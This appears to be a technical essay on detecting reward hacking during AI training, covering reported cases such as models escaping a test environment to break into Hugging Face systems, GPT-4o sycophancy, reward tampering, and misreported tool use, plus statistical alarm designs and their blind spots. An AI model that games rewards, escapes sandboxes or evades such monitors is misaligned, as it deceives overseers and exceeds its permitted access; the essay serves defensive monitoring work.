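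OpenAI does not call any of this reward hacking, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the case. It fits the definition loosely. The models earned extra reward for words that nobody had meant to reward, but their answers may otherwise have been as playful as OpenAI wanted.

### How a small slice disappears in an average

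OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up through "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric". The rarity of Nerdy responses may explain why no metric spiked. OpenAI's percentages imply that Nerdy responses averaged almost 80 times as many goblin mentions as other responses, but there were so few of them that the overall average was only about 1/27 of the Nerdy rate.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of all answers, then its rate rises to 21% in answers given under the Nerdy personality, which make up 2.5% of each batch. The overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. With 500 answers per batch, that is about 1.1 noise standard deviations, too little for a 3σ alarm to detect reliably on a single reading. Among the 12 or 13 Nerdy answers in the batch, the rise would be about seven standard deviations. If the rise took 1,000 steps, the overall rate would climb by about 0.001σ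 per step, a tenth of the slope that a 100-step rolling baseline almost completely absorbed in the earlier example.

OpenAI's percentages describe ChatGPT's traffic, and the company does not say how much of its training used the Nerdy prompt, so the word "goblin" may have been more or less diluted in training than in that traffic. An alarm would also have worked only if someone had thought to count goblins. Monitoring by slices, which a later section covers, solves only the dilution problem.

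Reusing answers also creates a problem for frozen baselines. A baseline frozen early in GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning would have come from a model that had probably already picked up the habit from its fine-tuning examples. The habit grew over several models, so measuring the full increase would have required a baseline from before the habit began.

In November, however, OpenAI compared the word's frequency with an earlier level and found a clear increase. Employees saw it and judged that it didn't matter much. NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage in a somewhat similar way, but through a series of such judgments, while OpenAI describes only one. OpenAI doesn't mention an alarm for creature words, so there was apparently none to retune.

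### A warning that lost to good metrics

OpenAI's best-known monitoring failure of 2025 happened much faster. On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

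Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update despite the testers' impressions because the results from users were positive.

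Those results were less independent of the training than they looked, because OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would probably do well in both training and the trials.

The case shows that a company can overrule a correct warning, but it is poor evidence about slow exploitation. OpenAI compares two releases and doesn't describe how quickly sycophancy grew during training. It also doesn't suggest that the testers had raised false alarms before, which would connect its decision with alarm fatigue. Afterwards, OpenAI made its process more sensitive, promising to add sycophancy tests and to block launches based on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good.

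### Cheating that OpenAI measured afterwards

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their security skills and broke into systems at Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The investigation produced better evidence of reward hacking that grew during a company's own training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), investigators reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common over the run and that training had then reinforced them. In one case, a model that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward.

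The investigators measured this increase only in retrospect, with a monitor they had made more sensitive to these behaviours using what they knew about the breach. An earlier version might have found less. OpenAI says it was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many of its large training runs, but it doesn't say whether this run was one of them or what would have set off an alert. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether the increase went unnoticed because nobody was monitoring the run, because the monitor didn't recognise the cheating, or because an alarm had a high threshold or a rolling baseline.

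An alarm can also fail whatever its settings. OpenAI's technical report on the breach measured how often models communicated with one another without permission during training. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, while the rate of the more serious cases rose sharply. If a monitor flags 100 messages in every batch and the serious ones among them increase from 1 to 10, an alarm on the total would detect no change, even with a frozen baseline and a low threshold.

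Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people also saw two warnings before the breach and did not act on them. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated it traced the activity to a test but advised that the test need not stop. Rogero's statement that OpenAI did not know about the activity until a system crashed in early July is therefore too strong. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the activity even after the crash.

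The responders' decision in June looks like the first step in the retuning argument, because they found a real signal and judged it tolerable. OpenAI does not say that earlier false positives influenced this decision, or that anyone adjusted the alert afterwards. The test also took place outside training, so the alert was not a missed chance to catch the cheating that had developed during training.

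OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This should make warnings harder to dismiss. It also makes false positives more disruptive, because work now stops when responders can't identify one in time, and that could give teams a stronger reason to retune the alerts.

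### Dismissed flags at Anthropic

Anthropic comes closest to describing the whole chain. It reports that its reviewers dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments, but it does not describe a change to the monitor itself.

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10% for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and put them back only after fixing them. Models were not necessarily cheating in all of the flagged environments. Reviewers had not dismissed earlier flags on all of them either, because the detection system had missed some.

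An experiment suggests that training a model on many such environments can do considerable harm. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments with flaws that models had exploited in at least one actual training run or that reviewers had found a model could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Flawed environments make up a much smaller part of ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show what dismissing the flags actually led to.

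### Hacks that monitoring caught, or could have caught

Companies have also noticed hacks in time to undo them. In February 2026, Anthropic saw that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version without these habits, and changed the environments. It does not say whether an alarm or a person reading outputs first revealed the problem.

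Cursor, which makes a coding tool, caught its model Composer reward hacking by monitoring how often the model edited code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on interactions with actual users and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The company noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and corrected the reward. The team says the editing rate falls "precipitously" without a correction, so the case shows that monitoring can catch a fast change but leaves open whether it would catch a slow one.

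The same team points out that in ordinary training on simulated tasks, a cheating model gets a higher score, and no check outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor used AI agents as monitors to find cheating on such tasks. In one case, the model reconstructed a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file. Companies have good reason to publish the hacks they catch, so we can't tell from these examples what share of all hacks they catch.

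Another rewarded habit reached users in GPT-5.1. The model used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested a way to find such problems earlier. Researchers take past conversations, replace the old model's last answer with one from the new model, and search the new answers for misconduct. This method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

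The method compares whole models, so it can detect a habit that grew slowly during training if the final model shows it often enough. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Its findings also depend on what researchers regard as a problem. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, while goblins were spreading. They report calculator hacking as the only new kind of misalignment they found, so they evidently did not count the goblins as misalignment.

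### What companies say about changing their monitors

The table shows how much of the retuning argument each account of a missed problem supports.

| Case | Signal that people saw but tolerated | Alarm made less sensitive | Problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Yes, the increase after GPT-5.1 | Not described | Yes, over several models |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Yes, the testers' impressions | Not described | Yes, until after release |
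| Cheating in OpenAI's training | None described during training | Not described | Yes, until the later investigation |
| Flawed environments at Anthropic | Yes, flags that reviewers dismissed | Not described | Yes, flaws stayed in training |
| Calculator hacking | None described | Not described | Yes, until after release |

No system card or incident report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe how a company raised a threshold, lengthened a delay or changed a baseline on a training alarm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) does have separate sections on monitoring training and on red-teaming the monitor, which means trying to get hacks past it. But the changes that companies announce mostly make monitoring stricter. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

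Besides tightening its criteria for dismissing flags, Anthropic hopes to work with environment builders so that more of the monitor's flags are correct. It does not say whether the builders will supply better information, which need not make the monitor less sensitive, or whether stronger evidence will be required to raise a flag, which probably would.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that retuning is harmless. A company is unlikely to publish that an engineer raised a threshold unless investigators connected the change to an incident. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is more informative because it looked for contributing causes and reported embarrassing ones, including warnings that staff failed to act on and monitors that did not cover the tests. It did not mention a loosened alarm, so retuning was probably not a major cause of that breach, but it could still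 have contributed to smaller hacks that nobody has investigated.

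## Which alarms stay quiet in healthy training and still catch slow exploitation?

An alarm with a frozen baseline goes off when a healthy model improves, while one with a rolling baseline can miss a slow hack because the baseline shifts along with it. Changing the settings can't solve this if the metric looks the same during healthy improvement and slow hacking. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may likewise be inadequate for AI agents that keep learning in everyday use. An operator can avoid the problem by monitoring a metric that stays level while a healthy model improves but rises when the model cheats. A frozen baseline then causes few false alarms, so the operator has less reason to loosen it.

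### The gap between the reward and a trusted check

The obvious candidate is the gap between the proxy reward and a more trustworthy score that isn't used in training, such as a careful reviewer's rating or results on a set of tests without the known loopholes. When the model gets better at the task, both scores rise and the gap stays roughly level. When the model exploits a flaw in the proxy, only the proxy reward rises, so the gap widens. Scoring every output this way usually costs too much, so the operator scores a sample.

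Wang and colleagues used this gap to help determine when hacking began in CHERRL, their environment with planted flaws, where a clean judge scored every output. To test that judge, two of the researchers scored outputs from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than the 0.08 gap that could count as the start of hacking, but random errors largely cancel out over many outputs. Errors in one direction don't cancel out, but a frozen baseline accounts for them as long as their size stays constant.

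How many checks an operator needs depends on the size of the gap, g. Let s₀ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores when no output contains the hack, and s₁ the standard deviation once some do. For an alarm set at 3 standard errors to have a 90% chance of catching the gap in one sample, the operator needs about

n = ((3s₀ + 1.28s₁) / g)² checks.

An average error of 0.095 corresponds to an s₀ of about 0.12 if the errors are normally distributed around zero. The table uses that value and a hack that adds 0.5 to the reward, as in CHERRL.

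| Outputs with the hack | Gap | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.08 | 65 |
| 8% | 0.04 | 220 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 780 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 2,900 |

The operator can, however, combine samples from many steps to find a slow hack. Suppose the operator checks five outputs at every step and adds up the differences with a CUSUM, while the hack from the earlier examples spreads to 20% of outputs over 2,000 steps. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the ramp formula from the section on delays gives a shortest achievable delay of about 400 steps. By then the hack has reached 4% of outputs, and the operator has run 2,000 checks. At five minutes each, these would take people nearly 170 hours, so the trusted check would probably have to be a stronger AI judge or a slower set of tests.

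*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a few trusted labels with many from an AI judge. The monitor corrects for the judge's average error, which it measures on outputs that also have a trusted label. In one test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. With one trusted label per step, the alarm went off at about step 530. With 15 AI labels added per step, it went off at about step 500, or step 450 with the best AI judge. The correction keeps the estimate of the error rate unbiased even if the judge is poor. But if a hack also fools the judge, the AI labels stop helping and the operator has to rely on the trusted ones again.

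Healthy training can widen the gap too. Flawed tests accept honest but buggy solutions, as probably happened with the coding problems described earlier. The gap also changes if someone updates a judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests for this with a fixed set of anchor items, whose scores should change only if the judge does. A rolling z-test on those scores gave false alarms in 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous monitoring gave false alarms in about 3% and still caught 83% to 100% of the real changes.

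An operator who finds that the gap alarm uses too many resources will probably run fewer checks. Halving the number of checks makes the smallest gap that the alarm can reliably catch about 40% larger, even if nobody changes the threshold.

### Rewriting outputs to see what the judge rewards

A cheaper approach is to change an output in ways that shouldn't affect its quality and see whether its score drops. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an output with different formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They make another five with the same formatting but altered content. If Δf is the average drop in score from the formatting changes and Δc the average drop from the content changes, then

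G = Δf / (Δf + Δc + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The test flags outputs with G above 0.6. A model that has learned to write better answers should lose points mainly when the content changes.

The researchers combined this test with two other detectors, one for falling agreement between the judge and people and one for invalid reasoning. On outputs that people had labelled, 74.2% of the combined system's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of the gamed outputs (its recall). These headline figures match the result for summaries scored by GPT-4, but other tables in the paper give 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for all tasks together.

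About 17% of the outputs in the study were gamed. If only 1% were gamed, just 11% or so of flags would be correct at the reported false-positive rate of 6.2%. An operator could still monitor the share of outputs flagged, as long as healthy learning doesn't change it. The evidence on this is encouraging, because the system flagged only 3.2% of outputs that showed legitimate improvement. If gaming spread to 20% of outputs, the flag rate would rise from about 6% to 21%, which would be easy to detect against a frozen baseline.

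In training runs with ten checkpoints, the warning came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality. The agreement detector may account for much of that lead. In one set of runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the ten checkpoints, and the detector triggered at the fourth. It works more like a trusted check than a stress test, which catches different problems.

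| Type of gaming | Caught by the stress test | Caught by the agreement detector | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting tricks | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| Agreeing with the user | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

The stress test can detect only tricks that its rewriting removes. It is also less reliable when formatting contributes to quality, as when headers make instructions easier to follow. When a rewrite fails the checks for unchanged meaning, the false-positive rate rises to 18.3%. Stricter checks halve the usual false-positive rate to 3.1% but reduce recall to 71.3%, a trade that many operators would accept.

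Some of the other adjustments in the paper are riskier. The method recalibrates its threshold every 20 checkpoints, and one version sets it at the 90th percentile of recent G values. That threshold rises as gaming spreads, and once gaming levels off, it flags only about a tenth of outputs, whatever share of them is gamed. The researchers also tested six other detectors on games and simulated robots, where gradual drift accounted for 22% of the missed cases they analysed. Akter and colleagues suggest thresholds that follow the baseline over longer periods, which could hide the same drift.

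### Comparing early and late outputs

A reader who sees one fluent answer can't tell that its friendly closing line was rare 200 steps earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that compares early and late outputs from a training run, guesses which feature has changed, measures how common it is at steps in between, and narrows down when it began to spread. The agent sees the tasks, outputs, grading criteria and proxy reward, but not the clean score.

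The researchers compared the agent with a general coding agent and two fixed monitors. Each fixed monitor read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged every step separately. All four detectors in the table used the same underlying model.

| Detector | Hacks found | Average distance from the reference onset | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison agent | 6 of 6 | 20 steps | $0.046 |
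| General coding agent | 6 of 6 | 33 steps | $0.057 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw the reward | 3 of 6 | 100 steps | $0.003 |

Both fixed monitors missed all three hacks on health questions. The comparison agent caught even the slow format hack, which would have had about a 40% chance of escaping a 100-step rolling alarm. It dated the onset to step 383, within the reference interval of 301 to 443. But the agent processed about 16 times as much text as the fixed monitors, so comparing steps may not explain the whole difference.

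An agent that inspects too few steps can also date a hack too late. With a small budget for inspecting the logs, the agent tended to date several hacks close to the end of the run, when they had become obvious. In an exploratory run with another model, the agent mainly compared the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

These results come from logs of finished runs that all contained hacking, so nobody knows how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. Healthy models change their style too, and the agent sometimes picked out the wrong change, as in the run that rewarded a friendly tone, where it reported padding with commentary instead. An operator could repeat the comparison every 50 steps of a 2,000-step run for about $2, but if each comparison had even a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run would produce two false alarms on average.

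There is no σ multiplier to raise here, but an operator tired of false alarms could, for example, tell the agent to ignore longer answers. The agent would then miss every hack that works by making answers longer.

### Splitting a metric into slices

An average can hide a problem that affects only some outputs, as with OpenAI's goblins. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) recommends calculating metrics separately for what a model writes before and after it uses a tool. In small experiments, Microsoft tracked how far the probabilities of individual tokens had moved from those of a reference model. After tool calls, the 95th percentile of this distance grew steadily, while in ordinary text it stayed stable or fell. Overall loss, reward and entropy showed no corresponding spikes. The problem was unstable training, which Microsoft distinguishes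 from reward hacking, but averages can hide both.

Slicing multiplies the number of alarms. Six metrics in 20 slices make 120 alarms, and if each had a 3σ threshold and independent noise, at least one would go off falsely on 15% of steps. To bring the combined false-alarm rate down to that of a single 3σ alarm, the operator would have to raise every threshold to about 4.2σ.

Slicing can still be worthwhile at that threshold. Suppose a hack affects only one of 20 equal slices. That slice moves 20 times as far as the overall average, but its noise is only about 4.5 times as large because it contains fewer outputs. So a hack that shifts the overall metric by 1σ shifts the slice by about 4.5 of its own standard deviations. The slice alarm then has a 59% chance of catching the hack in a single measurement, compared with 2% for the overall alarm at 3σ. A hack that spreads evenly across all tasks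 is harder to see in a slice, so the operator should keep the overall alarm too.

Slicing also removes false alarms caused by changes in the mix of tasks, but a metric that drifts in healthy training still drifts within each slice. Reward, for example, rises within each slice as the model learns, so slicing works best with the gap between reward and a trusted check, or with a flag rate. With 500 outputs per batch, each slice has only 25, and its 95th percentile depends on one or two of them, so the operator would need to pool several steps.

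Of these approaches, slicing probably tempts people most to retune, because muting the noisiest slice is easy and the other 19 still look like good coverage.

### Estimating which exploits will emerge

Ideally, an operator would get a warning before a hack is common enough to affect any metric. EleutherAI tried to provide one by estimating how likely a model is to use an exploit that it almost never produces. They trained a copy of the model to write exploits and had it generate reasoning that led to them. They then gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model and recorded how often it went on to exploit the task. To correct for this help, they used importance sampling, multiplying each success by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would have written those words itself and q is the probability under the method that produced them.

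The estimates were poor while exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Between the second and third measurements, the estimate fell a thousandfold even though the measured rate rose by half. An alarm on the estimate itself would be extremely noisy.

The trend was more informative. EleutherAI ranked 16 combinations of model and exploit type by how fast the estimate rose across the first two checkpoints. A combination in which exploits later exceeded 10% of outputs had a 90% chance of ranking above one in which they didn't. With a third checkpoint, every combination that later exceeded 10% ranked above every one that didn't.

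That task was easier than the one an operator faces. All six positive cases came from a model that the researchers had trained on exploits, and eight of the ten negative cases came from training on other data. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The method tends to miss exploits that look accidental, with no reasoning about cheating before them, and many early exploits were of this kind. It also needs examples of each exploit, so it can't warn of one that nobody has thought of. For now, the estimates seem more useful for deciding which exploits to search for than for triggering an alarm. Using them this way also leaves operators with no threshold to loosen.

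### A fast detector and a slow one

Even on a level metric, no single detector is best for both sudden and gradual changes. An operator can run two and split the false-alarm budget between them. If the budget is one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the fast detector can check single readings against a threshold of 3.29σ, and the slow detector can be a CUSUM with k = 0.25σ and h = 10σ against a frozen baseline. With independent, normally distributed readings, each gives a false alarm about once in 2,000 steps, so the two together stay within the budget.

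The fast detector has a 96% chance of catching a 5σ jump immediately, while the CUSUM needs about three steps. If the metric settles only 0.5σ above the baseline, the CUSUM goes off after 37 steps on average and the fast detector after about 380. Sharing the false-alarm budget raises the fast detector's threshold only slightly, since it would still be 3.09σ with the entire budget.

Separate budgets also limit the damage from retuning. When a bursty metric causes false alarms, the operator can raise the fast detector's threshold without making the slow one less sensitive. A very large burst could also set off the CUSUM, but capping how much one reading can add to the sum would prevent that.

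Healthy drift would set off the slow detector, as it would with rlwatch's frozen KL baseline, so the pair of detectors is worth running only on a metric that stays nearly flat during healthy training.

### Tests that ignore harmless change

Statisticians have also developed tests that allow some change and go off only when it becomes harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, begin with a measure of harm, such as a model's error rate, and a tolerance for how far it may rise. Their alarm goes off when

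lower bound on the current risk > upper bound on the original risk + tolerance.

The bounds allow for sampling error in both estimates. If the risk stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever getting a false alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that an ordinary test designed for one fixed sample will eventually give a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, even on a stable model.

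Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set an alarm to tolerate a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently set off the alarm, although people would probably find that distortion the least confusing. In a training run, the alarm could track the share of sampled outputs in which a trusted check finds cheating. Longer answers or a new style would not trigger that alarm.

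When the data drift, however, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which dilutes a late rise. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and after 2,000 clean steps a hack starts spreading by 0.01 percentage points per step. The hack reaches 5% of outputs 500 steps after it starts. The average reaches 5% only 2,000 steps after the hack starts, when it is in 20% of outputs, and the alarm needs further evidence before it fires. The test by Zhang, Cai and colleagues uses the same kind of average.

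Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. Later tests leave the clean early steps out of their averages. This weakens the guarantee, since false alarms will eventually occur, though on average no more than once every 1/δ steps.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) deals with harmless changes in the inputs. It ranks how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones. An imaginary gambler bets that the ranks aren't random, and an alarm goes off when the gambler's money has grown by a factor of c. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/c, or 1% when c is 100. When only the mix of inputs changes, and only mildly, the method adapts by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. For a hospital's model, slightly younger patients wouldn't set off an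 alarm, but a new infection that changed which patients got ill would.

For training, this could remove false alarms caused by a changing mix of tasks. But learning also changes the model's performance on a given task, so *WATCH* would raise an alarm when the reward improves. The operator would again need to apply it to a measure that stays level in healthy training, such as the trusted check's verdicts. Treating features of the model's answers as inputs would be a mistake, because the method could then adapt to the hack.

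The same caution applies to newer monitors that learn what kind of change to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports that such monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level on three real datasets, and that as few as 30 clean examples could control false alarms. However, they test for any change in the data, and a model in training changes all the time.

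Some methods, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), use no trusted labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, these methods rely on assumptions that are difficult to check. In their image experiment, a monitor without labels never went off, although the error rate had passed the limit. Reward hacking would be especially hard to detect this way, because an estimate of quality made without trusted labels may share the flaw that the model is exploiting.

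Adaptation can also hide the problem directly. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) examined a method that keeps adjusting its threshold to hold its error rate at a target. The method kept adjusting throughout a harmful change, so its own output didn't reveal the change.

Operators could retune a harmful-shift test by raising its tolerance, but a tolerance is easier to understand than a multiplier of σ. Anyone who raises it from 5% to 10% has decided to let the share of outputs in which the model cheats rise by up to 10 percentage points from its starting level, and a colleague can object to that without knowing any statistics.

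## How can a proposed retuning be tested before it is adopted?

An operator can add artificial rises to some logs of past training runs, then run the old and new rules over all the logs to find out what the new setting would miss. This replay test includes the metric's real noise and drift, which the formulas for delay leave out, and the operator knows exactly when each artificial rise began. *Network Volume Anomaly Detection and Identification in Large-scale Networks* (2016) also recommends artificial anomalies, because having experts label recorded traffic is slow and error-prone, and the recordings contain too few anomalies to test a detector thoroughly.

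### A replay test, step by step

The operator first collects logs from runs believed to be clean, preferably with tasks and settings similar to those of the next run. Estimating the false alarm rate accurately takes many logs. If a rule averages five false alarms per 10,000 steps, a single 10,000-step log could easily contain two or eight. Twenty such logs would contain about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. The operator should use some of the logs to set the thresholds and the rest to test them.

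The operator next adds the artificial rises, which should start at random points and have several slopes. Some should continue to the end and others level off, because a rule that catches a continuing rise may miss a low plateau. If the alarm tracks a flag rate, marking a growing share of outputs as flagged is better than adding a number to the curve, because the noise then changes with the rate. Better still, the operator can mix hacked outputs from earlier runs into the batches and have the judge score them, which tests the judge and the alarm together.

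*Data Drift Monitoring for Log Anomaly Detection Pipelines* (2023) used a similar design for software logs. Each simulation mixed abnormal data into a sequence of 1,000 data points, either permanently to imitate drift or briefly to imitate a passing anomaly. An operator could also add short, harmless bursts and count any alarms they cause as false positives.

The operator then adjusts both rules until they give the same number of false alarms on the unaltered logs, as Tokars and colleagues did when they held the alert rate constant. Otherwise, the rule that goes off more often will tend to look better. SigmaXL, a statistics package, can calculate the CUSUM limit that matches the false-alarm rate of a 3σ chart, but correlated readings would make that limit wrong. The operator can instead find the right limit by trial and error on the logs. The operator then runs both rules on the altered logs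 and records how many rises each one misses and how late it catches the others.

The table illustrates the result for three rules, using approximate calculations rather than real logs. The calculations assume independent, normally distributed readings that stay level in healthy training. The rolling rule compares each reading with the previous 100 steps and has a threshold of 3.4 standard deviations. The frozen rule has a threshold of 3.29σ, and the CUSUM has k = 0.25σ and h = 10σ. Each rule gives about five false alarms per 10,000 steps. The percentages show how often a rule raises no alarm within 1,000 steps of the start, and the step counts are median delays.

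| Added to the clean log | Rolling rule | Frozen rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Lasting jump of 4σ | 1%, 1 step | 0%, 1 step | 0%, 3 steps |
| Rise of 0.01σ per step | 20%, 430 steps | 0%, 120 steps | 0%, 60 steps |
| Rise of 0.001σ per step | 56%, over 1,000 steps | 3%, 510 steps | 0%, 230 steps |
| Rise of 0.01σ per step for 50 steps, then level | 58%, over 1,000 steps | 8%, 290 steps | 0%, 60 steps |

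The first row matters because a rule can raise an alarm during a rise by chance. The rolling rule raised an alarm during 44% of the slowest rises, but it would also have raised one in 39% of stretches with no rise. An operator who tested only jumps would conclude that the rolling rule was as good as the others.

If a retuning introduces a new kind of baseline, the old and new alarms should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. This doesn't work for a higher threshold, because matching the rates would undo the change. The operator should instead test both thresholds as they are, along with a third candidate, such as a CUSUM tuned to the higher threshold's false-alarm rate. The team can then see whether it could reduce false alarms by the same amount with fewer misses.

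If a metric drifts in healthy runs, the ranking in the table can reverse, because the frozen rule would then need a threshold of around 100σ to keep false alarms to five or fewer. An operator who ran the replay test would see this before relying on a frozen baseline for a metric it doesn't suit.

### What the logs can't show

A replay test can't reveal hacks that leave the metric unchanged. If a judge doesn't flag an exploit, the flag rate stays level however far the exploit spreads, so every rule that uses the flag rate will miss it. Mixing in known hacks helps only with exploits that resemble them.

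The other weakness is that a log treated as clean may contain a slow hack that nobody noticed. The frozen rule and the CUSUM would go off repeatedly on that log, and the operator would count those alarms as false and raise their thresholds. The rolling rule would rarely go off, so it would keep its threshold. The test would therefore be biased towards the rolling rule, which is the worst at detecting slow hacks. Before using a log, the operator should have someone compare early and late outputs from the run, and look closely at any log in which only the frozen rules go off.

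### How chemical plants control changes to alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have had written rules for changing alarms for years. The main ones are the US standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA, 2016); its international counterpart, IEC 62682; and the industry guide EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA, 2024), now in its fourth edition. Bad accidents prompted much of this work. Before an explosion at a refinery in Pembroke, Wales, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to an official report quoted in *Improved Process Performance Using “Best Practices” in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009).

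Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a vendor's guide to ISA-18.2, describes the process. A team first reviews every proposed alarm and keeps only those that indicate an abnormal condition the operator must act on. The team records each alarm's limit, cause, consequence and recommended response in a master database, so that engineers can learn years later why it exists. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers who inherit a machine-learning system often lack this information about its thresholds.

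Changing a limit requires authorisation, and the system should log who made the change, when, and the old and new values. An operator can temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, which the standard calls shelving, but the alarm comes back after a set time, and the system must display all shelved alarms. Engineers should also periodically compare the running settings with the master database. Siemens gives the example of a limit that someone has changed from 10.0 to 99.99.

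A training team could adopt most of this with little effort. If a planned change of tasks is expected to make reward jump, the team could shelve the drift alarm for 200 steps instead of disabling it for the run. A script could compare the configuration file with the last approved version at the start of each run. The team should be more careful with the rule that every alarm must require action. A single weak alert about a slow rise rarely requires any, so a reviewer who applies the rule strictly might delete the only alarm that could reveal such a rise.

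US law requires operators of hazardous liquid pipelines to follow some of these practices. Under eCFR's *Control room management*, they must identify safety-related points with inhibited or false alarms every month. They must also check the alarm limits and review the whole alarm plan at least every 15 months.

### Do these rules work, and what do they cost?

Plants can reduce the number of alarms. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* describes how Irving Oil reviewed more than 4,000 tags, the labelled points in its control system, in seven weeks. Afterwards, the refinery had 35% fewer configured alarms, and the daily alarm rate in two units had fallen by 45%. Hewitt and Andow reported on 37 operator consoles and found that plants could reach EEMUA's target for the average alarm rate. But no console stayed below ten alarms per ten minutes throughout, and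 the size of the peaks had little to do with how thoroughly a plant had reviewed its alarms.

Fewer alarms may not lead to better decisions. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) says that alarm management had until then rested on "faith rather than proven results." In its simulator test, 11 working operators dealt with a compressor failure and a hidden valve fault. Alarms that adapted to the state of the plant cut the number of alarms in an emergency from about 250 to five, and the operators found the work much less demanding. Yet the plant burned off about the same amount of gas either way. Automating routine steps reduced both workload and waste. The abstract of the journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), reports that alarm management affected workload and performance, but this result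 comes from a joint test of both outcomes, which can be significant because of workload alone.

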